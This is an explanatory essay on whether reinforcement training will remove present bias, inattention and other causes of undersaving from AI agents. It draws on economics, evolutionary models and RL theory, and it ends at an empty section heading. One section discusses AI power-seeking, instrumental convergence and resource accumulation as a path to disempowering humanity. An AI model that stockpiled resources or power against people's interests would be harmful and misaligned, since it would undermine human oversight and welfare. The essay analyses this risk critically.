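# Why training may remove human-like undersaving from AI agents

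## What undersaving is and why AI agents might not share it

Saving means holding back a resource for later use. The resource is usually money, but it can also be food, fuel, time, computing power ("compute") or an option that an agent keeps open. Undersaving means saving less than the agent's own long-run objective calls for. A person who wants a comfortable retirement and plans for it but then spends the money is undersaving, while a person who saves little because they care little about old age is not.

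Economists attribute much human undersaving to present bias and inattention. Present bias is the extra weight people give the present, which makes them abandon their own earlier plans. Inattention is a failure to notice or act on information relevant to a decision. Whether AI agents would also undersave is an open question. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It may have to work within a budget of money, compute or time, and whatever it uses early in a task is unavailable later. How agents manage their budgets also matters for the debate about whether capable AI systems will tend to accumulate resources and power.

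### Three ways to save too little

An agent that "saves too little" may have an unusual preference, may be acting against its own plans, or may have failed to notice something. A small example shows the difference. Suppose an agent has 120 units of some resource to consume over three periods, with no interest. Consuming an amount c in a period gives it utility ln c (the natural logarithm), so each extra unit in that period adds less utility than the one before.

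An agent's discount factor is the weight it gives to a payoff one period later. Economists write it δ, and reinforcement learning researchers write it γ. With δ = 1, a payoff counts equally whenever it comes, and an unbiased agent gets the highest total by consuming 40, 40 and 40. When the second period arrives, it has 80 units left and still wants to consume 40 and 40. Such an agent is time-consistent, meaning that if nothing unexpected happens, it still wants to follow its earlier plan.

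Present bias is modeled with a second number, β, which multiplies every future payoff, so the weights on successive periods become 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fits this form to household finances. Discounting is steady when β = 1 and present-biased when β is below 1. With log utility and no interest, an agent divides its resource in proportion to the weights. If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the weights over three periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so an agent with 120 units consumes 60 and plans to consume 30 in each later period. When the second period arrives, its weight rises to 1 while the third period's stays at 0.5. The agent therefore divides its remaining 60 units two to one, consuming 40 and then 20 instead of the planned 30 and 30.

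The path 60, 40, 20 yields the same sum of utilities as an even 36.3 units per period, or about 109 units in all, so the bias in effect wastes 11 of the 120 units. Foresight alone would not change the agent's choices in this example. Even if it knows that its later self will take two-thirds of whatever remains, 60 is still the best first choice under log utility and its biased preferences. A locked account that released 30 units in each later period would at least hold the agent to its plan.

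An agent with no present bias but a low discount factor of about 0.62 also consumes 60 in the first period. It plans to consume roughly 37 and 23 in the other two, and it follows that plan. Its consumption path looks much like the present-biased agent's, but this agent is impatient and does not undersave, because it got what it wanted.

An inattentive agent can make the same first choice for a different reason. Suppose that δ and β are both 1 but the agent fails to notice that it will need anything in the third period. It consumes 60 and saves 60 for the second period, when it discovers the oversight and splits what is left into 30 and 30. A reminder before the first choice would have led it to consume 40 in each period. The same reminder would not change the present-biased agent's choice, because that agent already knew about the third period.

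| Agent | Plan in period 1 | Actual consumption | Undersaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (δ = 1, β = 1) | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 | No |
| Impatient (δ ≈ 0.62, β = 1) | 60, 37, 23 | 60, 37, 23 | No |
| Present-biased (δ = 1, β = 0.5) | 60, 30, 30 | 60, 40, 20 | Yes |
| Inattentive (δ = 1, β = 1) | 60, 60, 0 | 60, 30, 30 | Yes |

An observer who saw only the first period could not tell the last three agents apart. Similarly, Cheung (2024) writes in *Time Preference* that differences in people's patience predict how far-sighted their choices are in general, but not whether they give in to temptation or lose self-control. An experimenter can detect present bias only by varying whether the sooner reward is immediate or, better, by offering the same person the same choice again once the sooner date has arrived.

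Training may affect these failings differently. Suppose it favours whatever behaviour earns the highest total over all three periods. The even path earns 11.07 in log utility and the present-biased path 10.78, so training has a loss to correct. The inattentive agent also falls short, with 10.90, but training can correct the oversight only if the neglected need turns up while its consequences still count towards the reward. A training process that gives later outcomes little weight, however, will tend to produce an impatient agent, and nothing in that process marks the impatience as an error.

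### Saving against uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what it will have and what it will need. Uncertainty about either gives it another reason to save, and the extra saving that results is called precautionary saving.

An agent with log utility, δ = 1 and no bias earns 100 now. If it is certain to earn 100 next period too, it saves nothing, because its consumption is already even. If it will instead earn 50 or 150 with equal chance, it saves about 11.2, even though the average is still 100.

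The reason lies in marginal utility, the value of one more unit, which for log utility is 1/c. At a consumption of 100 an extra unit is worth 0.01. Next period it would be worth 0.02 if income turned out to be 50 and about 0.0067 if it turned out to be 150, which averages 0.0133. The bad case gains more in urgency than the good case loses, so a unit is worth a third more next period than it is today, and the agent moves units forward until the two values meet. If s is the amount saved, they meet when

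1/(100 − s) = ½ · 1/(50 + s) + ½ · 1/(150 + s),

which gives s ≈ 11.2. A wider gamble calls for a bigger reserve: with incomes of 10 or 190 the agent would save about 31. None of this requires it to care more about the future than before.

Present bias can eliminate the reserve. If β = 0.75, the agent values next period's extra unit at 0.75 × 0.0133, which is 0.01, the same as today's, so it saves nothing. Saving 11.2 would have been optimal under its own long-run objective, so it is undersaving, although someone who knew only its average income would see nothing odd. But a low balance does not always mean undersaving. *The Adequacy of Household Saving* simulates households that save for retirement and against uncertain earnings and lifespans. Even households that look identical to an observer have a range of optimal wealth levels, some of them low.

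### What people do

Laibson and colleagues looked at US households in which the head had finished high school but not college. Most of those with a credit card carried expensive debt on it from month to month. Yet households in their fifties with card debt still held average net wealth of more than four times the average income for their age. Their borrowing looks impatient, while their saving looks patient. The values that best fit both the debt and the wealth are β = 0.53 and a yearly δ of 0.99, close to those in the 120-unit example. This estimate depends on the assumption that card debt costs 11% a year after inflation. If it costs 6%, steady discounting fits the same data.

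Experiments tend to find a milder bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) describes a classroom experiment in which 697 Chinese high-school students divided payments between two dates, first a week before the earlier payment and then again on the day of that payment. The second decision corresponds to the second-period revision in the 120-unit example. The median student took 4% more money early when deciding on the day, and the estimated β for money was 0.65.

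The clearest evidence for inattention comes from reminders. In *Getting to the Top of Mind*, Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2016) ran field experiments with three banks and found that reminder messages helped customers with new commitment savings accounts meet their targets. They attribute this to people keeping ordinary consumption in mind but overlooking some large, irregular future expenses. Inattention is harder to separate from procrastination in workplace pensions. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that at one large US employer, 68% of employees felt that they saved too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and 3% did. Either procrastination or forgetting would produce that pattern.

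Economists disagree about how much people undersave overall. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are Retirees Falling Short?* contrasts an index that puts half of US households at risk of a shortfall in retirement with studies of optimal saving in which fewer than a tenth fall short.

### The dispute about AI agents

One argument for expecting AI agents to save heavily is that their computation is limited, so they can't work out in advance everything they will need. An agent that knows this about itself is in the same position as the earner whose income may be 50 or 150. Its uncertainty comes from its own unfinished reasoning instead of the labour market, but the same arithmetic applies, and it should keep a reserve. Such agents would therefore stockpile money, compute and other resources.

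People look like a counterexample. Their computation is limited and their futures are uncertain, and many of them still save less than they think they should. The reply is that human undersaving has causes of its own, and that training would remove them. Three pressures are supposed to do the work:

- Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards behaviour that earns more reward, would favour agents that do well over the long run.
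- Competition would remove agents that run short, leaving the field to those that kept enough in hand.
- AI systems have no evolved appetites, so they would lack the hunger and temptation that pull people towards the present.

The opposing view is that AI agents become short-sighted anyway, because of limited training horizons (how far ahead consequences still affect the reward used in training), noisy forecasts and human data. Noisy forecasts can produce as-if discounting, which is behaviour that looks impatient but comes from uncertainty or error rather than from caring less about the future.

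The stockpiling argument has a weakness even without considering training. Limited computation leads an agent to hold a reserve only if it recognises the limits of its own forecasts. Otherwise, it behaves like the inattentive agent above and consumes 60 units in the first period. The savers studied by Karlan and colleagues seem to overlook their irregular expenses in this way. The same shortage of computation can therefore raise or lower saving, and an AI agent might well show both effects in different parts of one task.

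The threat of running out of a resource can make an agent more cautious or less, depending on how far ahead it looks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents whose choices add to or use up a resource, and which must stop if it runs out. When the resource is low, agents with a long horizon become cautious, but agents with a short horizon take more risk because they do not bear losses beyond what they have left. The model assumes perfectly rational agents, so it does not directly support the idea that limited computation leads agents to stockpile.

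### Why it matters for resources and power

Some AI safety researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power over people because they think power is a convergent instrumental goal, one that is useful for a very wide range of final goals. Resources such as money, energy and compute are a form of power. An agent that habitually undersaved would be bad at accumulating them, so if training removes undersaving, it also removes one reason to doubt the researchers' prediction.

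Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of that forecast holds in a formal model. Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. From each position the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, and a wider set means more power. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney gives it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, and works out which of two positions it would choose.

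If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The agent will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, if the risk is small enough. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute could widen an agent's options in this way, though the suggestion is heavily idealised.

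Tarsney's proofs assume that agents are certain their utilities will not change and that they will go on maximising expected utility at every later choice. A present-biased agent does not meet this assumption. In the 120-unit example, it carries 60 units into the second period, planning to consume 30 in that period and 30 in the next, but it then weights the two periods differently and consumes 40 and 20. The proofs therefore do not cover savers like Laibson's households. They would fit AI agents better if training removed present bias, so the dispute over undersaving matters to the debate about power.

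Even for agents that meet the assumption, the forecast has gaps. Most choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and saving does too, since a unit saved can't be used today. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would accept any outcome except the tenth prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second position, where its chance is 3 in 12, to the first, where it is 1 in 9. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals therefore can't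 predict which position it will choose.

The forecast is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome almost at will, because such power helps with nearly every goal. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things.

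Removing undersaving does not by itself produce excessive accumulation. In the 120-unit example, removing the bias raises first-period saving from 60 to 80, but the agent uses up every unit by the end. In the precautionary example, the right reserve is 11.2 out of 100, so holding back 50 would also be a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, notes that with everything else fixed, a larger set of available policies cannot lower the best result an agent can expect. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response, and the agent should count those costs when deciding how much to acquire.

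Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that arguments about power often conflate: that a resource would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. The first does not establish the second, nor the second the third. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An agent without present bias or inattention follows its objective more closely. How much of a resource it accumulates then depends on that objective, what else the agent values, and how hard the next unit is to get.

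## Three explanations of human impatience and what each predicts for AI

The argument from evolved appetites works only if appetites are what make people impatient. There are at least two other explanations. People may not know how likely a promised reward is to disappear, or they may forecast the future badly. Either could also be true of an AI agent that has no appetites. These explanations were developed for people and other animals, so any prediction for AI extends them to a new case.

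Economists are trying to explain a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A person with a constant discount factor reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. For a hyperbolic discounter, the value falls as 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness, so the early days of a delay reduce the value by a much larger proportion than later ones. With k = 0.1 per day, a reward loses 9% of its value on the first day of delay, but less than 1% of its remaining value on day 101.

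A person who reapplies such a curve each day will sometimes change their mind. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrow an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they tend to put the job off, even though it will then take longer. The β weights in the 120-unit example simplify this curve by putting all the extra steepness in the first step.

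### Evolution and appetites

Some biological models try to explain why people discount the future at all. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) derives a specific interest rate from genetics. It assumes that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation changing them could spread. People should then be indifferent between any two options that pass on their genes equally well.

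Consider a mother who can use a resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the return one generation later, at the age the mother is now. At the same age, the two women can expect the same number of future births, so the resource does as much for the daughter as it would have done for the mother. But the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so the return must be twice as large to make up for it. If the population is growing at a rate ρ, a birth one generation later also makes up a smaller share of the gene pool. With an interest rate i and a generation of T years, the mother is indifferent when

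e^(iT) = 2e^(ρT), which gives i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

Population growth was close to zero for most of human history. Rogers set T to 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and got an interest rate of 2.4% a year, close to long-term real rates. The ln 2 term comes entirely from sexual reproduction and would be zero if children were genetic copies of their parents.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that Rogers's result does not follow. His equation describes a mother who already saves something for this purpose and is indifferent about saving a little more. But mothers can make many such transfers. A 20-year-old can save for a newborn to use at age 20, and a 30-year-old can save for a newborn to use at age 30. Rogers's formula would require an interest rate of about 3.5% for the 20-year-old and 2.3% for the 30-year-old.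 One market rate cannot satisfy both, so for most of these transfers the best amount is either zero or as much as possible, and the equation doesn't apply.

Robson and Szentes built an example in which people live for at most three periods. Mothers save for their children, who use the resources when they are younger than their mother was when she saved them. The interest rate then depends on how much consumption improves survival at each age, and it need not equal ln 2 per generation. Robson and Szentes also fault Rogers for valuing all children of a given age alike, by the number of births a child of that age could expect. Children who receive more from their parents survive better, and in the example, ignoring this leads to too little saving. Robson and Szentes reject the figure of ln 2 but still endorse the general approach, and relatedness of one-half still matters in their model.

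Their criticism does not affect a simpler reason for discounting. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) considers a parent who could have a child this year or next. The parent survives the year with probability S, and meanwhile the population grows by a factor φ, so one birth becomes a smaller share of it. A birth planned for next year is therefore worth S/φ of a birth now. Natural selection favours parents who discount at the rate ln φ − ln S, which is the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

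But this rate looks too low. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers of 1% for ten-year-olds and 4% for sixty-year-olds, with almost no population growth over the long run. Studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12% to 20%.

Part of the gap may come from disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose 98% of people survive in 39 years out of 40, and only 20% survive in the fortieth. Mortality then averages about 4% a year. If the population is stable in the long run, adding growth to mortality suggests a discount rate of 4%, but Robson and Samuelson's model gives 6%. In an ordinary year, 2% of people die and the population must grow by about 4% to make up for the disasters, so a parent who delays a birth loses 6% relative to everyone else. The disasters do not reverse this loss, because they hit early and late breeders alike.

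These models explain impatience but not why people abandon their plans. The evolved discount rates are tied to particular ages. In Rogers's calculations, a 20-year-old woman discounts at 5.9% a year between the ages of 20 and 25, at 5.0% between 25 and 30, and at about 1% through her thirties. At 20, she values a benefit that arrives when she is 30 at about 78% of the same benefit at 25. At 25 she still does, because the 5.0% rate still applies to the years between them. A hyperbolic discounter's rate is always highest for the near future, so she would value the later benefit less, relative to the earlier one, once the earlier one was at hand.

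Robson and Samuelson reach the same conclusion in a different way, so the conclusion does not depend on the details that Robson and Szentes criticised. They find plausible conditions in which discount rates fall with age when disasters affect some ages more than others. They also construct a case in which infant mortality varies with the parent's age and discount rates rise with age. Neither pattern leads to a reversal, because a person makes the same trade-off between ages 9 and 10 whether they consider it at age 1 or age 9.

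An AI agent has no births to bring forward, so it does not inherit such a discount rate. Even if it did, it would be impatient but time-consistent, like the agent with δ ≈ 0.62.

Appetites are a more plausible cause of present bias. In the 1990s, the economist George Loewenstein proposed that visceral drives such as hunger, thirst, pain and drug craving can take over behaviour for as long as they last. They grow stronger when relief is close and crowd out unrelated goals. People in a calm state also underestimate how strongly a drive will affect them later. Someone might plan a budget after lunch and break it when they get hungry before dinner, even though they care about their retirement as much as they did before.

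Dasgupta and Maskin suggest why evolution might have produced urges that favour rewards that are close. In their model, a reward may arrive earlier than expected. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush worth 100 calories, due to ripen on day 5, or a blackberry bush worth 125 calories, due on day 10. Viewed from the start, each bush has an 8% chance of ripening on any earlier day, and crows strip the bushes at a rate of 10% a day. The blackberries are then worth about 72 calories to the bird and the raspberries 68, so it watches the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened or been stripped by day 4, much of the blackberries' chance of ripening early has passed, while the raspberries are due the next day. The raspberries are now worth 91 calories and the blackberries 87, so the bird does better by switching.

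The bird can't observe the chance of early ripening, so evolution gives it an urge that suits the average case. The urge misleads it when the timing is fixed. Dasgupta and Maskin describe experiments in which pigeons chose a larger, later reward but often switched to a smaller one as the smaller one came near, though waiting would have been better for them. Many of the pigeons that kept switching eventually learned to peck a key that stopped them from switching. People do much the same when they put their holiday savings in an account they can't touch until Christmas.

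If drives like these cause present bias, an AI agent without them should have none. But Dasgupta and Maskin's model gives some reason to doubt this. The blackbird errs because it applies a rule that worked in one environment to another that looks the same. Training could give an AI agent a similar rule. If waiting rarely helped in its training tasks, the agent might spend its budget early in a task where waiting would help, and so undersave even without such drives.

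### Not knowing whether the reward will last

A promised reward may never arrive, because the debtor may default or another animal may find the food store. If the chance of loss per unit of time is a known constant λ, called the hazard rate, the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Someone who values the reward at its expected value will discount it at the constant rate λ.

Peter Sozou, in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), considered what happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. The person must then average the chance of survival over every rate that λ might be, weighting each by its probability f(λ). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the condition under which this average is exactly a hyperbola:

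∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), taking the integral from 0 to infinity.

An exponential prior with mean k, which is f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), meets this condition. Multiplying it by e^(−λt) gives (1/k)e^(−λ(t + 1/k)). The integral of e^(−λa) from 0 to infinity is 1/a, and here a is t + 1/k. The average chance of survival is therefore

(1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 0.1 per day, a reward has a 50% chance of lasting 10 days and a 9% chance of lasting 100. If the hazard rate were known to be 0.1, the chances would be 37% and about 1 in 22,000. The reward is much more likely to last 100 days when the hazard rate is uncertain because λ might be very small, and those cases make up almost all of the reward's chance of surviving that long. Once the reward has lasted t days, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt), which is half its original value after 10 days.

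The resulting choices look like human ones. A person with k = 0.1 who is offered 100 now or 120 in five days values the later payment at 120/1.5 = 80 and takes the 100. If the offer is 100 in 30 days or 120 in 35, the same person values the payments at 25 and 26.7 and prefers to wait.

But these are answers to two separate offers. Suppose the person chooses the 120, and both payments are still available on day 30. The expected hazard has now fallen to 0.025, so the 120 has an 89% chance of lasting another five days and is worth 106.7. The person keeps waiting, as planned. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of procrastination in the tax example, because a person who has watched an obligation survive for weeks should discount the future less than before.

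So an unknown hazard leads to reversals only if the agent fails to learn from the reward's survival. Suppose that an agent with the 120-unit budget might be shut down at any time, with a hazard rate that it doesn't know but expects to be 1 per period. Its chances of reaching the second and third periods are 1/2 and 1/3. It consumes 65.5 units in the first period and plans to consume 32.7 and 21.8 in the others. If it reaches the second period and updates its estimate of the hazard rate, it follows that plan. If it goes back to its original prior instead, it gives the third period only half the weight of the second, and consumes 36.4 and 18.2 units.

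Sozou's explanation predicts hyperbolic discounting in AI agents wherever hazards are unknown. An agent might not know how long its task will run, whether its operator will withdraw its budget, or whether a tool that works today will work tomorrow. An agent that really may lose its budget is right to use more of it early. But it undersaves if it overestimates the hazard, or if it starts every session with the same prior because it has no memory of earlier ones.

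*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's account into two assumptions: that the perceived chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value the reward at its expected value. The steepness of the discount curve then measures how risky the person thinks the delay is, not how much they dislike waiting. Telling an AI agent that its budget is guaranteed for the whole task should flatten the curve, if the agent believes it.

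### Noisy forecasts

A reward can be certain to arrive and still be hard to value in advance. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models an agent that cares equally about all periods but sees later ones less clearly, and so behaves as if it discounted the future.

The agent starts with a prior belief that rewards of a certain kind have an average value μ and a variance σ_u². It then imagines the particular reward on offer and gets an estimate s = u + ε, where u is the true value and ε is random noise. The noise grows with distance: for a reward t days away, its variance is σ_ε²t. Because the agent knows that its estimate is noisy, it does not take it at face value. It moves only part of the way from its prior towards the estimate, and its best guess is μ + D(t)(s − μ). By Bayes' rule, D(t) is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between rewards:

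D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1 / (1 + (σ_ε²/σ_u²)t).

If the prior average is zero, the average guess is D(t)u. An observer who knew the true values would think the agent was multiplying each one by a hyperbolic discount function. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard discounting model to the agent's choices would estimate exactly this function, even though the agent doesn't discount at all.

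With a variance ratio of 0.1 per day, which Gabaix and Laibson use in an illustration, the agent responds to only half the value of a reward 10 days away. If the noise variance is cut to a tenth, the agent responds to about 91% of the value.

| Delay | Weight when the ratio is 0.1 per day | Weight with a tenth of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 days | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 30 days | 0.25 | 0.77 |
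| 90 days | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Suppose the agent can have a reward worth 100 now or one worth 120 in 10 days. With the noisier forecasts, it values the later reward at 60 on average and takes the 100. If the two rewards are 60 and 70 days away, it values them at about 14.3 and 15 and prefers the later one, but on day 60 it will switch to the earlier one. With a tenth of the noise, it values the later reward at 109 when the earlier one is immediate, so it waits in both cases and its preference no longer reverses.

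An agent could get this improvement by averaging ten independent simulations, since averaging n of them divides the variance by n. An AI agent can run ten forecasts with little compute, but forecasts from the same model may share mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

The same model can also produce present bias of the β kind. This happens if the agent sees the present perfectly and all future dates with the same noise variance. D(t) is then 1 today and a constant below 1 at every later date, so the agent behaves as if δ were 1 and β were that constant. When the noise variance equals the prior variance, β is 0.5. An observer could mistake this agent for the present-biased agent in the 120-unit example.

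The present-biased agent has a reason to want a locked account, because it can see that its later self will take too much. Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no such reason. It changes its mind because it has better information, and it would not want to stop itself from using that information.

Noise can make an agent save too much as well as too little, because the agent's guesses move towards its prior average, which need not be zero. Suppose that future needs average 40 units and that D(t) is 0.5. The agent will guess that a need of 100 is about 70 and that a need of 10 is about 25. It will therefore save too little for the large need, much like the savers studied by Karlan and colleagues, and too much for the small one. Some uncertainty remains after the guess, with a variance of (1 − D(t))σ_u². A cautious agent should hold a reserve against it, which may offset some of the shortfall.

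Gabaix and Laibson give another version of the model, which is closer to inattention. A future situation has N parts, and the agent pictures only n of them, so on average it responds to a fraction n/N of the true value. Picturing more parts, or parts further in the future, takes more effort. If the situation has 20 parts, the agent has 100 units of effort, and each part takes one unit per day of distance, the agent can picture all 20 parts at 5 days, 10 at 10 days, and 2 at 50 days. It therefore acts as if its discount weights at those distances were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. An agent with more computing power could picture more of the future and would look more patient.

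Some evidence from people and animals fits this account. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% a second in an abstract choice task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to choose more patiently, as do people given an hour to think before dividing work between now and later. Stable time preferences would not easily explain why patience changes with the form of the task or with time to think.

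Noisy forecasts can produce even effects that seem to come from appetites. Hungry people tend to overestimate how hungry they will be later, which Loewenstein and colleagues call projection bias. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an agent uses a good's current value as a clue to its future value, and relies on that clue more when its forecasts are noisier. An AI agent that estimated next week's need for compute from today's would be doing the same thing.

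This explanation predicts that an AI agent's as-if discounting will shrink as its forecasting improves and will vary by subject. An agent that forecasts the cost of software projects well but household expenses badly should seem patient when planning software projects and impatient when planning household spending.

### Taking away the delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested how much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the choice. Participants valued delayed payments in the usual way, by going through a list of choices between a fixed later payment, usually between $40 and $52, and a series of smaller amounts paid sooner. The point where a participant switched showed how much the later payment was worth to them. Delays ran from one week to seven years.

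The researchers then removed the delay but kept the calculation. In these "atemporal mirrors", participants valued an immediate payment, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time. The correct answer here is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64. It doesn't depend on patience or self-control, and any other answer could cost the participant money. Five hundred people did 18 tasks with delays and the same 18 as mirrors, in random order.

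People chose in much the same way in both. They valued payments too low when the payments shrank only a few times and too high when they shrank many times. In the tasks with real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β and δ model to the mirrors, they recovered the correct monthly δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85. In an ordinary experiment that β would count as strong evidence of present bias, but here it can only be a mistake in valuation.

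Individuals tended to make similar errors in both kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.34 between matching answers. This suggests a common cause, though differences in real patience could also explain much of the variation.

In another experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments, said how confident they were, and repeated some of the choices. They expressed at least some doubt in 75% of decisions and gave a different answer in 60% of the repeated ones. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were unsure and by a factor of 2 when they were sure. Among decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was 10% as strong as among the rest.

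Those payments were hypothetical, as were the delayed payments that Enke and colleagues compared with the mirrors. But the results were similar when 500 other participants had a chance of receiving the real food-delivery vouchers they chose, with delays of up to a year. The researchers also made the task harder for another 302 people by writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and imposing a 25-second limit. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the hyperbolic pattern became stronger.

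Complexity did not explain everything. To test for present bias, Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by the same amount, and people became more patient. The implied yearly discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points in the tasks that had a matching mirror and rose by about 4 points in the mirrors. The effect of the added delay was unrelated to how unsure people were. Enke and colleagues conclude that this small present bias is real, but much smaller than estimates based on the shape of the discount curve imply.

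These results support Gabaix and Laibson's general idea but not every detail of it. Their model attributes the noise to the difficulty of foreseeing the future, but a mirror involves no future payments. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty lies in combining several pieces of information into one value. An AI agent that can calculate 0.96¹² exactly should make no error in a mirror, but it would still have to estimate what it will need next month, and exact arithmetic would not help much with that.

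### What the explanations imply for AI

The explanations make different predictions about an agent with no appetites, and they suggest different ways to change its behaviour.

| Cause of impatience | Prediction for an AI agent without appetites | What should reduce it | Reason to want a locked budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetites | No present bias | Removing the drive | Yes, if the agent foresees the urge |
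| Unknown hazard | Hyperbolic discounting wherever hazards are unknown | Learning the hazard rate | No, if the agent updates its estimate |
| Noisy forecasts | As-if discounting that shrinks as forecasting improves | Better forecasts | No |

Human impatience may well have all three causes, in proportions that depend on the reward. Cheung and colleagues found a milder bias for money than for other rewards, which is consistent with appetites mattering more when people choose between things they consume directly. AI agents mostly manage money, compute and time. Experiments by Enke and colleagues suggest that, for resources like these, most of the hyperbolic pattern comes from errors in valuation, which an agent without a body can also make.

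AI agents lack evolved appetites, which is a reason to expect less present bias in them, but they may still save too little. If an agent spends its budget too early, a researcher could try to find the cause by changing one condition at a time. Guaranteeing the budget should help if the agent spends early because it might lose the budget, and an accurate forecast of what it will need later should help if it can't foresee this itself. If neither changed its behavior, and it accepted a locked budget when offered one, it would look much more like a person with a self-control problem. An agent with an impatient objective would also spend early, but it would have no use for the lock.

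## What reinforcement learning rewards and how the training horizon limits it

Reinforcement learning can easily give an agent an impatient objective, but in its standard form that objective cannot be present-biased. Whether training removes undersaving depends on how far into the future its rewards extend and whether the learner can link a late reward to an early choice.

### The discounted return

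A reinforcement learner follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a choice. Later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward at step 11 is worth γ times the same reward at step 10. That ratio is the same whether the agent compares the two at step 1 or at step 10, so the passage of time alone gives the agent no reason to change which one it prefers.

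The Bellman equation expresses the same idea. If V(s) is the highest return that the agent can expect from situation s, then

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the situation that follows, and the average covers whatever chance may bring. The function V appears on both sides. The value that the agent places today on reaching s′ is the value that it will try to achieve once it gets there, so today's plan is still the best plan tomorrow. A present-biased agent would need two functions. It would weight tomorrow by βγ when choosing what to do now, but by γ alone when planning how to trade tomorrow against the day after.

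Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved that an agent is time-consistent in every environment only if the weights it uses later are its original weights multiplied by a constant. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only discounting with a fixed γ meets this condition. The β weights don't meet it, because the second period gains weight relative to the third once the second arrives.

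The 120-unit example becomes a training problem if the reward in each period is the log of consumption. With γ = 1 and an episode of three periods, the even path earns a total reward of 11.07, against 10.78 for the present-biased path. Training therefore favours the even path if the learner tries something close enough to it to discover the difference, but simulated learners do not always do so.

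The path depends on γ. Solving the Bellman equation backwards shows that the agent should consume everything it has left in the last period, a share 1/(1 + γ) of what it has in the second, and a share 1/(1 + γ + γ²) in the first. If γ = 0.5, this gives about 69, 34 and 17. An agent trained this way is impatient but consistent, because when the second period arrives with 51 units left, its best choice is still to consume 34 of them. By the undiscounted standard it scores 10.60, which is worse than the present-biased agent. But by its own discounted standard, its path scores 6.71 and the even path only 6.46, so training would push a patient agent towards spending sooner.

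### Where the reward stops

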